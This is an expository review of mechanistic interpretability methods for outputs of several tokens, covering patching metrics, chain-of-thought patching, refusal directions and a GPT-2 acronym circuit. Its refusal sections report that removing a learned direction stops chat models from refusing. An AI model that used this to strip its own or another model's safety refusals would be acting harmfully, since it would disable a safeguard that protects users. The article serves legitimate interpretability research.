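# Mechanistic interpretability of multi-token predictions in language models, and how it differs from single-token circuit studies

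## How a language model writes several tokens, and what a single-token circuit study does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. In a language model, researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a small part of the model's computation that accounts for a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name.

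Most circuit studies explain how a language model picks one next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. An acronym, a long sum, a list or a line of verse takes several tokens, so explaining how the model writes any of these requires explaining several choices, each of which can depend on the earlier ones.

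Engineers also use "multi-token prediction" for a separate subject, training models to predict several future tokens at once. An ordinary model predicts only the next token, but it can still produce acronyms and verses by running repeatedly.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model over the text so far, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running vector that every later component reads from and adds to.

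The text then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and after them an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information within each position. If x stands for the residual streams on entry to a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the stream after the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and all their outputs. A component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of it.

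An attention head has two functions that researchers can study separately. One set of weights determines which positions the head takes information from, and another determines what information it takes and how it writes this into the current position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, sets out the mathematics of both. Since the MLP works on each position separately, information moves between positions only through attention, and a mask prevents any position from receiving information from later ones.

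After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position, the only position with access to the whole text, into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can divide a token's logit into the direct contributions of individual components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains this decomposition. It is only approximate where the model rescales the stream just before the final matrix, as GPT-2 does.

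### From one token to the next

A forward pass outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program that runs the model picks a token, either the most probable one or one sampled from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Suppose the answer to a question is "New York", which takes two tokens. The first pass processes the question and produces "New". The second processes the question plus "New", and the model predicts "York" at the position of "New".

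The internal values from the first pass remain available in the second. Because of the mask, the residual stream at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the values at earlier positions. The software may store those values or recompute them, but they are the same either way, and attention heads at the new position can read from all earlier positions. "York" can therefore depend on the words of the question, on intermediate results that the model computed at earlier positions, and on the token "New".

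The order of the layers limits what a head can use from earlier positions. A head in layer 10 reads the vectors that earlier positions held on entry to layer 10. If a result first appears at an earlier position in layer 11, that head cannot use it, but a head in layer 12 can. No head can read what the last layer adds, so it influences the following passes only through the token that the program picks.

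When a model writes "York" after "New", the text alone doesn't show when the model computed "York". It may have represented "York" internally before it produced "New", or it may have computed "York" only once "New" was in its input. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation and intervene on it.

### Tools for looking inside

Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another run, to see whether the output changes. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a sentence about Mary and again on the same sentence about Anna, then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the model now outputs "Anna", that head carried the name. The second sentence is called the counterfactual input. One argument for using such an input, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point to in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability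 methods, is that the model actually produces the patched-in value, unlike noise or an arbitrary constant.

In ablation, the researcher sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average, then measures how far performance falls. Like patching, ablation tests cause and effect.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe may even learn the task itself instead of uncovering what the model represents, and they recommend following it with a causal test.

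A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal values that each stand for one recognisable concept. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild an internal vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions. A transcoder is a similar network that reproduces the output of an MLP.

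Researchers can explain one output with a feature circuit, also called an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another. The graph describes a replacement network, and small reconstruction errors can build up until that network diverges from the original model. Features are also not always a better unit of analysis than neurons. When Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a concept inside a model, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

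Steering adds a vector to a model's internal values to push the output towards or away from a concept. One way to compute the vector is to average the residual stream over texts that show the concept, average it again over texts that show the opposite, and take the difference. A multiplier sets the strength. If the vector also represents other concepts, steering changes how those appear in the output too.

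### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, correctly predicts this name. The researchers chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

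They built their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and items that were all single tokens. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

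Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's signal only along chosen paths. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the clue, which was the repeated name.

The heads with the strongest direct effect in favour of "Mary" are in layers 9 and 10 and act at the final position. These name mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name and looked at which tokens it promoted. The name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

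The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. They patched the signals that shape the name movers' attention and found a group called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). These heads attend from the final position to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to John. They rely on heads at the second "John" that detect the repetition. The signal passed between these heads mostly carries the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Altering the position signal in the repetition-detecting heads produced at least 88% of that drop, while changing the name but not its position produced less than 8%.

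The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. One class lowers the logit of the name it attends to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found another class, the backup name mover heads, when they ablated all the known name movers at once to check that they had missed none. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. In any ablation study, then, a small drop does not prove that the ablated part was inactive before its removal.

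To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. (Setting heads to zero had given noisy results, probably because later components rely on the average value.) The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. It did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. They did so for random sets of heads, but the researchers also searched for sets that would make them differ, and found one with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The study also does not explain what the MLPs after the first layer do, although GPT-2 small fails the task without them.

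The analysis depends heavily on the choice of task. The task has one output position, so every trace starts from the same place, and one correct token, so a single logit represents the whole answer. It also has one obvious wrong token, "John", and subtracting its logit from the correct token's cancels whatever raises both equally, such as a general signal that a name comes next. If the answer were a two-token name, the researchers would need two forward passes, and an intervention that changed the first token would also change the text from which the model predicts the second.

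Even with these simplifications, a circuit for indirect object identification covers a narrower set of sentences than its name suggests. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of the task, for example with three people instead of two or with passive sentences, and ran an automatic circuit search on each. They compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant's sentences, and in the seventh, neither did.

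### One-token answers as the norm

Automatic searches of this kind treat the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the signals between them as edges. They score each edge by how much patching it changes the output and keep the edges that score highest. Mueller and colleagues rate the resulting circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)).

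Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer for the original input and the correct answer for the counterfactual input, and the empty model has every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure. This form of the metric requires two competing tokens at one position. Some search procedures also don't distinguish between positions. ACDC, an early and influential procedure, keeps or drops each edge at all token positions at once, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The resulting circuit can't show that an edge matters at one position and not at another.

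The standard tasks suit these methods. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes indirect object identification with names that are single tokens in every model tested, two sets of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter, and arithmetic on numbers of at most two digits. Rai and colleagues also study arithmetic, using only sums whose operands and results are single tokens, and cite earlier work as precedent. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and multiple choice as "established circuit discovery tasks", and *Circuit Condensation* (August 2026) tests four "token-level behaviors".

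In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) studied questions closer to those people actually ask models, but still only single-token answers. They searched for the circuit behind a model's answer to an individual exam question, and found that 1.3% of the model's edges recover about 60% of its behaviour on average. One of their examples describes a patient with sarcoidosis and leg pain and asks for the likely cause. The circuit accounts for the letter "A", but not for how a model would write out the diagnosis it stands for, "avascular necrosis of the femoral head". Wu and Barez acknowledge this restriction, which they ascribe to "all existing circuit discovery methods", and explain that attributing an output to components across several forward passes is complex.

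"All" is a slight overstatement. A year earlier, Sun (2025) wrote "almost all" of the literature in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. He also proposed two ways to score an intervention when the output is several tokens long, next-token patching and joint-token patching.

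## Choosing what to measure when the output is several tokens

A patching or ablation experiment compares the model's output before and after an intervention, so the researcher needs a number that summarises the output. The logit difference works well for a one-token answer. An answer of several tokens comes from several forward passes, each with its own logits, so the researcher has to decide which passes to score, what text to place before each token and how to combine the scores. These choices can change which components appear to matter, because the same component can have no effect on one measure and a large effect on another.

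Compute also limits the choice of measure, because a circuit search may have to test thousands of edges. Most searches therefore use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an internal value by the gradient of the score with respect to that value. Sun explains that this method covers every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary activation patching needs a forward pass for each component. Attribution patching requires a score that changes smoothly with the model's internal values, such as a logit or log-probability, which rules out a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on a finished text.

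In the formulas below, x is the prompt and a₁, …, aₙ are the tokens of a reference answer, which may be the correct answer or text the model wrote earlier. P stands for the original model's probabilities and Q for its probabilities after the intervention.

### The first token as a stand-in

The cheapest option is to ignore everything after the first token and measure

logit(a₁) − logit(b₁),

where b₁ is the first token of a wrong answer. This turns the problem back into a single-token study, and all the standard tools work. Some tools allow nothing else. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, for example, define a task's metric as a function of the model's next-token logits.

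Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give reasons for using the first token. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, writing one digit per token, and replaced 5% of the training answers with wrong ones that the model could only memorise. They then studied only how the model predicts the first digit of the answer. When they appended the correct first digit to a prompt with a memorised wrong answer, the model wrote the rest of the correct sum almost perfectly. Ablations also suggested that the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts that digit, matters most. The first digit therefore largely determines whether the model gives the memorised answer or the computed one, which is the behaviour they wanted to explain. Measuring only the first digit would be poorly suited to studying how the model computes the units digit, which it predicts three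 passes later.

Chat models are a harder case because they often open with a stock phrase. *My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text* (both 2024) examined multiple-choice tests in which evaluators take the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* compared this letter with the answer the model wrote and found that the first token "heavily misrepresents" the text. One reason for concern is that some letter always has the highest probability, even if the model goes on to refuse to answer. First-token scores also depended more on the prompt's format than the written answers did. *Look at the Text* found written answers more robust to changes in the question, except in Mistral, the only model tested whose first token matched its text.

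A first token's probability is also a poor guide to the quality of what follows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced a model to start its solutions to school maths problems with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth most probable. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B assigned a probability of 0.995 to the most likely first token and about 0.0000003 to the twentieth, but it solved almost the same share of problems with either. In the base model, which has not had chat training, accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. A component of the chat model could therefore have a large effect on the first token and almost none on whether the answer is right.

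An intervention can produce the same mismatch. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked small models questions they often could not answer, and the models either refused or invented something. Kazei pushed the model's internal state just before the first answer token along a "refusal" direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, 100% of the answers then opened like a refusal, mostly with a phrase beginning "As", so a first-token metric would have shown complete success. But only about a third of the answers were refusals, and the others went back to answering the question.

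### Scoring each token of a reference answer

To include the later tokens, a researcher can compute a logit difference at each position t:

mₜ = logit(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − logit(bₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". Every token before position t comes from the reference answer, even if the model would have written something else. This is called a forced prefix, or teacher forcing. Because the whole text is known in advance, one forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the logits for every position. Work on three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 scores each letter with a logit difference of this kind.

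The formula needs a wrong token bₜ at every position, and ordinary prose has no obvious candidate. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found one for steering. They wanted to know which parts of a model carry the effect of a steering vector that makes the model refuse or comply. They had the steered model write a response to use as the reference answer. At each position, they gave the steered and unsteered models the same prefix of this response. The steered model's top token served as aₜ and the unsteered model's as bₜ. They left out positions where the two tokens matched, since the formula would subtract a logit from itself. They then averaged each edge's effect over the remaining positions and all responses.

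The average doesn't show which token an edge affects. An edge that matters for one word in fifty can receive the same score as one with a weak effect throughout. Leaving out positions where the models agree on the top token also discards any change in probability too small to alter that token. The unsteered model is given the opening of a refusal as its prefix, so it may continue the refusal without steering, and later positions are then left out even if steering affects them. Cheng and colleagues partly address the dependence on one prefix by repeating the analysis with the unsteered response as the reference, which measures how edges move the model away from the steered behaviour.

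Another way to combine positions is to add up log-probabilities:

S(a) = Σₜ ln P(aₜ | x, a₁…aₜ₋₁).

The sum of the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens is the log-probability that the model writes exactly that answer, so this metric doesn't need a wrong token for comparison. To measure a preference between two answers, the researcher subtracts one sum from the other. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) does this for models that read values off bar charts. It alters a chart so that the correct answer changes, for example by making a bar one tick taller. If the answer changes from 40 to 45 and the model writes one digit at a time, both answers start with "4" and a first-token metric cannot separate them.

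Niu and colleagues ran the model on the altered chart and patched in values from the original. They computed the margin M = S(original answer) − S(altered answer) for the original run, the altered run and the patched run, and reported

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered).

An R of 1 means the patch fully restores the original preference. In Qwen2.5-VL, patching the image region around the top of the bar gave 0.78, while patching the unchanged part of the bar gave 0.33. Longer answers tend to have lower summed log-probabilities, but R compares the same two answers in every run, so a constant penalty for length cancels out.

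A sum also hides which tokens a patch affects. If a patch doubles the probability of the first token and halves that of the second, S(a) stays the same. This matters more as the reference gets longer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the summed log-probability to study which words of a prompt drive a model's answer and which drive its explanation of that answer. The explanations were up to 400 tokens long, and every token in them, including articles and stock phrases, adds a term to the sum.

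### Next-token patching and joint-token patching

Log-probabilities of a reference answer register changes only in the tokens of that answer. The two measures that Sun proposed compare the model's entire probability distributions instead. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. It is zero when the intervention changes nothing and grows as Q departs from P. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat.

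Next-token patching adds up the divergence at each position under a forced prefix:

NextToken = KL(P(t₁ | x) ‖ Q(t₁ | x)) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ KL(P(tᵢ | x, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(tᵢ | x, a₁…aᵢ₋₁)).

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences:

JointToken = KL(P(t₁…tₙ | x) ‖ Q(t₁…tₙ | x)).

For two tokens, the joint measure splits into the divergence at the first token plus the average divergence at the second, where the average runs over the first tokens that the original model would write:

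JointToken = KL(P(t₁ | x) ‖ Q(t₁ | x)) + E_{t₁∼P}[KL(P(t₂ | x, t₁) ‖ Q(t₂ | x, t₁))].

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the model starts its answer with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and the reference answer starts with A. After B, the model writes C or D, again with probability 0.5 each. A patch leaves the first token and everything after A unchanged. After B, however, it cuts the chance of C from 0.5 to 0.1 and so raises the chance of D to 0.9. Next-token patching covers only the text after A, so it reports 0. Under joint-token patching, the divergence after B is

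0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511.

Since the model writes B half the time, the joint score is 0.5 × 0.511 ≈ 0.26 nats.

An unlikely reference answer produces the opposite error. If the reference started with B but the model wrote B only 1% of the time, the same patch would score 0.511 on next-token patching and about 0.005 on joint-token patching. Next-token patching forces the prefix, so it gives full weight to a text that the model rarely produces.

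The joint measure requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an exact score for a two-token answer requires comparing the second-token distributions after each of the 50,000 possible first tokens, and a third token raises the number of prefixes to 2.5 billion. The researcher would instead sample continuations from the original model and average over them, which can miss a large change after a rare token. Sun used next-token patching, which can be computed exactly, for his study of addition.

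Both measures give a positive score whether a patch makes the right answer more likely, makes it less likely, or only shifts probability between two wrong tokens. They also compare P and Q after identical prefixes, so if a patch changes the first token but not how the model continues from any given token, every later term is zero. The score is then the same whether the new first token leads to a similar answer or a completely different one.

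### Two routes from an early component to a later token

An early component can affect a later token in two ways. Attention heads at later positions can read values that the component helped compute at an earlier position (the internal route). The component can also change a token that the model emits, which then becomes part of the model's input (the text route).

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a question whose answer is "New York" and patches in values from a question whose answer is "Los Angeles". If the model now writes "Los Angeles", the patched component may have carried information about the first word only, because a model that has just written "Los" would probably write "Angeles" next without any patch.

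A forced prefix removes this ambiguity because the patch can no longer affect the second word by changing the first. The researcher fixes the first word as "New" and measures whether the patch still makes "Angeles" more likely relative to "York". Any effect must have travelled through internal values. However, "New" is such a strong cue for "York" that it can mask a real internal signal. The test also creates a situation that rarely occurs otherwise, in which the internal values favour one city and the text favours another.

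In free generation, the model continues from its own output after the intervention. This shows how the intervention changes the finished text, but it doesn't separate the effect carried by the model's internal values from the effect carried by the changed text. To isolate the effect of the text, the researcher can force the changed token without intervening on any internal value.

| Experiment | Internal values at earlier positions | Text before the later token | Route that can carry the effect |
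|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention with a forced prefix | Changed | Unchanged | Internal |
| Changed token forced, no intervention | Unchanged | Changed | Text |
| Intervention with free generation | Changed | Can change | Both |

Kazei ran the experiment in the middle row on Qwen3-1.7B. Forcing a refusal opening, with no push to the internal state, led to an actual refusal about a third of the time, the same rate as with the push. The push therefore seems to affect the rest of the answer mainly through the opening words. Gemma 2 2B may be different, since a push smaller than the internal state led to completed refusals in 30–40% of cases and a larger one in 87%. The larger push may also affect the rest of the answer directly through the internal state, unless it just produces opening words that commit the model more firmly.

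The distinction between the routes also depends on where the intervention applies. Cheng and colleagues add their steering vector at every position, including those of newly written tokens. The vector can therefore change a later token directly, in that token's own forward pass, without acting through earlier values or earlier text. Studying the influence of an early position alone requires restricting the intervention to that position.

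A forced prefix is unsuitable for some questions, such as whether a model plans ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if its representation of a later token also shapes the words that lead up to it. Fixing those words would rule out that effect, so tests on rhyming couplets alter the planned rhyme word and let the model write the line again.

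### Scoring freely generated text

Text that the model generates itself has to be graded. For sums, the researcher can check for an exact match with the correct string. Open-ended answers usually call for fixed rules or a second language model as judge. Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B to sort its own answers into correct, wrong and refused. A second judge with web search mostly agreed with its labels (kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

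Such grades come closest to what users care about, but they are coarse. If the model always picks the most probable token, a patch that cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the text unchanged and scores zero. Generation is also slow. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 edges from the steering layer onwards, so testing each one on a 64-token answer would take more than half a million forward passes per prompt. Attribution patching cannot speed this up because the grades have no useful gradient. A common compromise is to use a smooth score to search for components and then check the most promising ones by free generation.

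### Clean-to-clean patching for open-ended text

Patching normally takes its replacement values from a second example with a different correct answer. Sun calls this noisy-to-clean patching. A request for an explanation or a story has no single correct answer, so it may be unclear what would count as a matching second example.

Sun's alternative, clean-to-clean patching, uses the model's own response to a prompt. After the model writes the response, the researcher runs the model on the prompt followed by padding tokens in place of the response, and stores the internal values. This padded run is the baseline and represents the model before it has written anything. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt and response, replacing components' values with those from the padded run. A component is important if replacing its values makes the model less able to reproduce the response.

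With attribution patching, the method takes about as much compute as an ordinary circuit search, plus the generation of one response. It needs no second prompt and no wrong answer. But a padded text differs from a real response in every respect, including grammar, format and topic, so components that only help the model write fluent English can rank alongside those that determine what it says. A well-chosen second prompt would cancel the effects of these general components, as the three-name sentences did in the study of indirect object identification. The result also describes only one sampled response, and the model might have given a different one.

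### Attribution that passes through generated tokens

Some studies aim to find which parts of the prompt led to a given piece of output, without identifying components inside the model. Attribution methods do this by scoring each earlier token for its influence on the next one. But in a long answer, the prompt may affect the final sentence mainly through intermediate steps the model wrote. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual practice keeps only the scores for the prompt's direct influence on the chosen output and discards the rest.

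Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps them all. It runs an existing attribution method for every generated token, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each token add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which each row lists the influences on one token. The total influence along all paths, direct and indirect, is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

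where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths with one token in between, A³ those with two, and so on.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p₁ and p₂, and the response has two, g₁ and g₂. Sentence g₁ depends 0.9 on p₁ and 0.1 on p₂, while g₂ depends 0.1 on p₁, 0.2 on p₂ and 0.7 on g₁. If we count only direct influence on g₂, p₂ appears twice as important as p₁. CAGE also counts the influence through g₁, which gives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 for p₁ and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 for p₂, so p₁ now ranks above p₂.

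Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems into which they had inserted irrelevant sentences. They measured how evenly each method spread its scores over the relevant sentences. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, with an average improvement of 40%. The gains were large for methods that delete or replace sentences, but small or absent for gradient-based methods in the two 8-billion-parameter models. In a second test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt and checked how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons across three datasets.

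The graph's nodes are tokens or sentences, whereas the nodes of attribution graphs in feature-circuit work are internal features. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it cannot show one sentence suppressing another, and its matrix formula assumes that influence multiplies along a path. It also does not separate the internal route from the text route. Replacing g₁ changes both the text the model receives and the values it computes at those positions, so a strong link from g₁ to g₂ could reflect either. Every generated token needs its own attribution, so the computation required grows with the length of the response. Walker and Ewetz limit this by working with whole sentences.

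### Patching along a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked inside a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for the signals that such a chain provides. They ran it twice on arithmetic word problems, once with a worked example that led it to write out steps and once with an example that gave only the answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", which marked the position where the model produces its answer.

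The researchers took the output of one attention head at one token of the chain and inserted it into the run without a chain, at the position after "The answer is". They repeated this for every token, layer and head, and scored each patch in two ways. The first score measured how much of the difference between the two runs the patch recovered in the margin between the correct answer token's logit and the highest logit of any other token. The second compared the full probability distributions, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

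Patching any single head did not move the output meaningfully towards that of the run with a chain of thought. Dura and colleagues therefore grouped the chain's tokens by part of speech, chose the most influential heads for each group and patched them all together, which did shift the output. Patching in values from a different word problem had a weaker but noticeable effect, and random values had none. The transfer between problems suggests that part of the signal is not specific to one problem and may be a general effect of having reasoned in steps.

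Scanning one token of the chain took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a chain of 100 tokens takes around 50 minutes, even for this small model. A successful patch shows that a value from the middle of the chain can push the model towards the answer when moved to the answer position, but the model may never move it there by itself. The patched run also contains no written steps, so the method misses any effect the chain of thought has through its text, which might be much of its effect.

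*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a similar transplant, patching the full internal state at one token of a chain of thought into another run, but it scores the text that the model then generates. These patches often led to the correct answer, and states from some tokens did so with much shorter output than the original chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends the procedure to 25 tasks and uses the outcomes to find directions that help the model answer a question directly. After this intervention, the model still writes out steps where the question requires them. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the patched state already contained the solution, since the state may only have prompted the model to work it out in the text.

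### Tracing from a direction

Refusal has no defining token. A model can refuse with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and it can begin in any of these ways and still comply. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that many chat models represent refusal along a single direction in the residual stream: removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. This makes it possible to replace the output score with an internal one,

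s = h · r,

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The researcher then asks which earlier components raise s.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* does this in Gemma 2 2B, measuring s in layer 15 at the last position of the prompt. It computes the gradient of s with respect to layer 5 values and looks for sparse autoencoder features that point the same way. For a harmless question about an experiment with bacteria, one of the strongest features represented infectious disease. When the researchers amplified this feature at the prompt positions only, the model declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". The generated text confirms the effect and fits the feature's meaning. The evidence comes from three hand-written prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance, and the researchers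 chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

A method that needs even less compute relies on the residual stream being a sum of component outputs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) takes each component's average output on harmful prompts, subtracts its average output on harmless ones, and projects the difference onto the refusal direction to get the component's share of that direction. In Qwen3-4B and a Mistral model, an attention component seven to ten layers earlier contributed more than many that were closer. The calculation counts only what a component writes along the direction itself, so it would miss the contribution of a head that detects a dangerous word and passes this on to a later MLP, which then writes the refusal signal.

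Ablation can pick up such indirect effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) removes heads and MLPs and measures how far the projection falls, but cautions that this finds the components that most affect the projection and does not fully describe the circuit. Because the score measures the projection at the chosen layer, it leaves out the later computation that turns the signal into words.

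The formula also makes choosing a direction look simpler than it is. Kazei used different methods to obtain three refusal directions for Qwen3-1.7B. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so tracing back from each could lead to different components, yet pushing along any of them made most invented answers open like refusals. Most of the answers that opened this way did not become refusals, so a component that raises the projection may explain how an answer starts without explaining whether the model refuses.

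## Three-letter acronyms in GPT-2

GPT-2 small tends to continue the text "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with W, V and Z. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced this behaviour to a circuit of eight of the model's 144 attention heads. They chose to study this behaviour because the answer takes three consecutive tokens and, as far as they knew, no earlier mechanistic study had examined a multi-token behaviour.

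An acronym is about as simple as a three-token answer can be, since the model copies each letter from one word of the prompt. But unlike in indirect object identification, the model must also track which word to copy from. The same three words are in the text at every step, and the model must copy from the first, then the second, then the third.

### Prompts and score

Every prompt has the same layout:

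| Position | The | C₁ | T₁ | C₂ | T₂ | C₃ | T₃ | ( | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The | W | reck | V | ibe | Z | ipper | ( | W | V | Z |

C is a word's capital letter together with the space before it, T is the rest of the word, and A is a letter of the acronym. The model predicts A₁ at the position of the bracket, A₂ at the position of A₁, and A₃ at the position of A₂. Every prompt has the same layout, so the researchers could patch the same position in each one and average the results.

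Few English words fit this layout. GPT-2's tokenizer merges frequent strings, so many common words are a single token, and so are common letter sequences such as "ABC". From a list of 6,775 common nouns, the researchers kept the 381 that split into two tokens with the capital letter alone in the first. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms, 2,740 split into three single-letter tokens. Leaving out those with Q, U or X, which begin few common nouns, reduced the number to 1,154. The researchers then drew acronyms at random, filled each with nouns that fit, and stopped at 800 prompts to save computation. (At this last step the paper gives the number of available acronyms as 152, without explaining the difference. If 152 is right, each acronym appears about five times with different words.)

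Acronyms like WVZ are rare, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them and has to work them out from the words. The filters remove about 93% of all letter combinations, including familiar ones that GPT-2 writes in one or two tokens. The study therefore explains how the model spells out an unfamiliar acronym one letter at a time, which may differ from how it writes a well-known one. The results do not seem to depend on using real nouns, since the researchers got the same results with words made up of a capital letter and one to three random lower-case tokens.

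The score for each letter is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, with the correct earlier letters already in the text (a forced prefix). Unlike the score for indirect object identification, it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer in advance. It ignores every token that is not a capital letter, so it would not show whether the model gave the highest logit to a closing bracket before the acronym was complete.

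Across all letters and prompts, the score averaged 2.22. García-Carrasco and colleagues translate this into a probability difference of about 90.2%, but the number is really the correct letter's share of the probability that it and its strongest rival have between them:

e^2.22 / (e^2.22 + 1) ≈ 0.902.

An average score of 2.22 means the correct letter is about nine times as probable as the next best one. The average does not measure how often GPT-2 gets all three letters right.

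### Three ways to corrupt a prompt

To trace where each letter comes from, the researchers ran the model on altered prompts and patched the resulting internal values into its run on the original prompt. They altered the prompt in three ways for each letter. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CKL", the alterations look like this:

| Alteration | Prompt | What the patch traces |
|---|---|---|
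| None | The Cane Knee Lender (CK | |
| Current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | The letter that the model should copy |
| Previous words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | Information from the words before it |
| Previous letters | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | Information from the letters already written |

Changing the current word changes the correct letter, here from L to T, but not the clues about the model's place in the acronym. In the early layers, only patches at the word's capital letter mattered, and replacing the residual stream there lowered the score by up to 5. From layer 8 onwards, the effect shifted to the last position in the text, where the model predicts the next letter. Some components in layer 8 or later must therefore move information about the letter from the capital letter's position to the last position.

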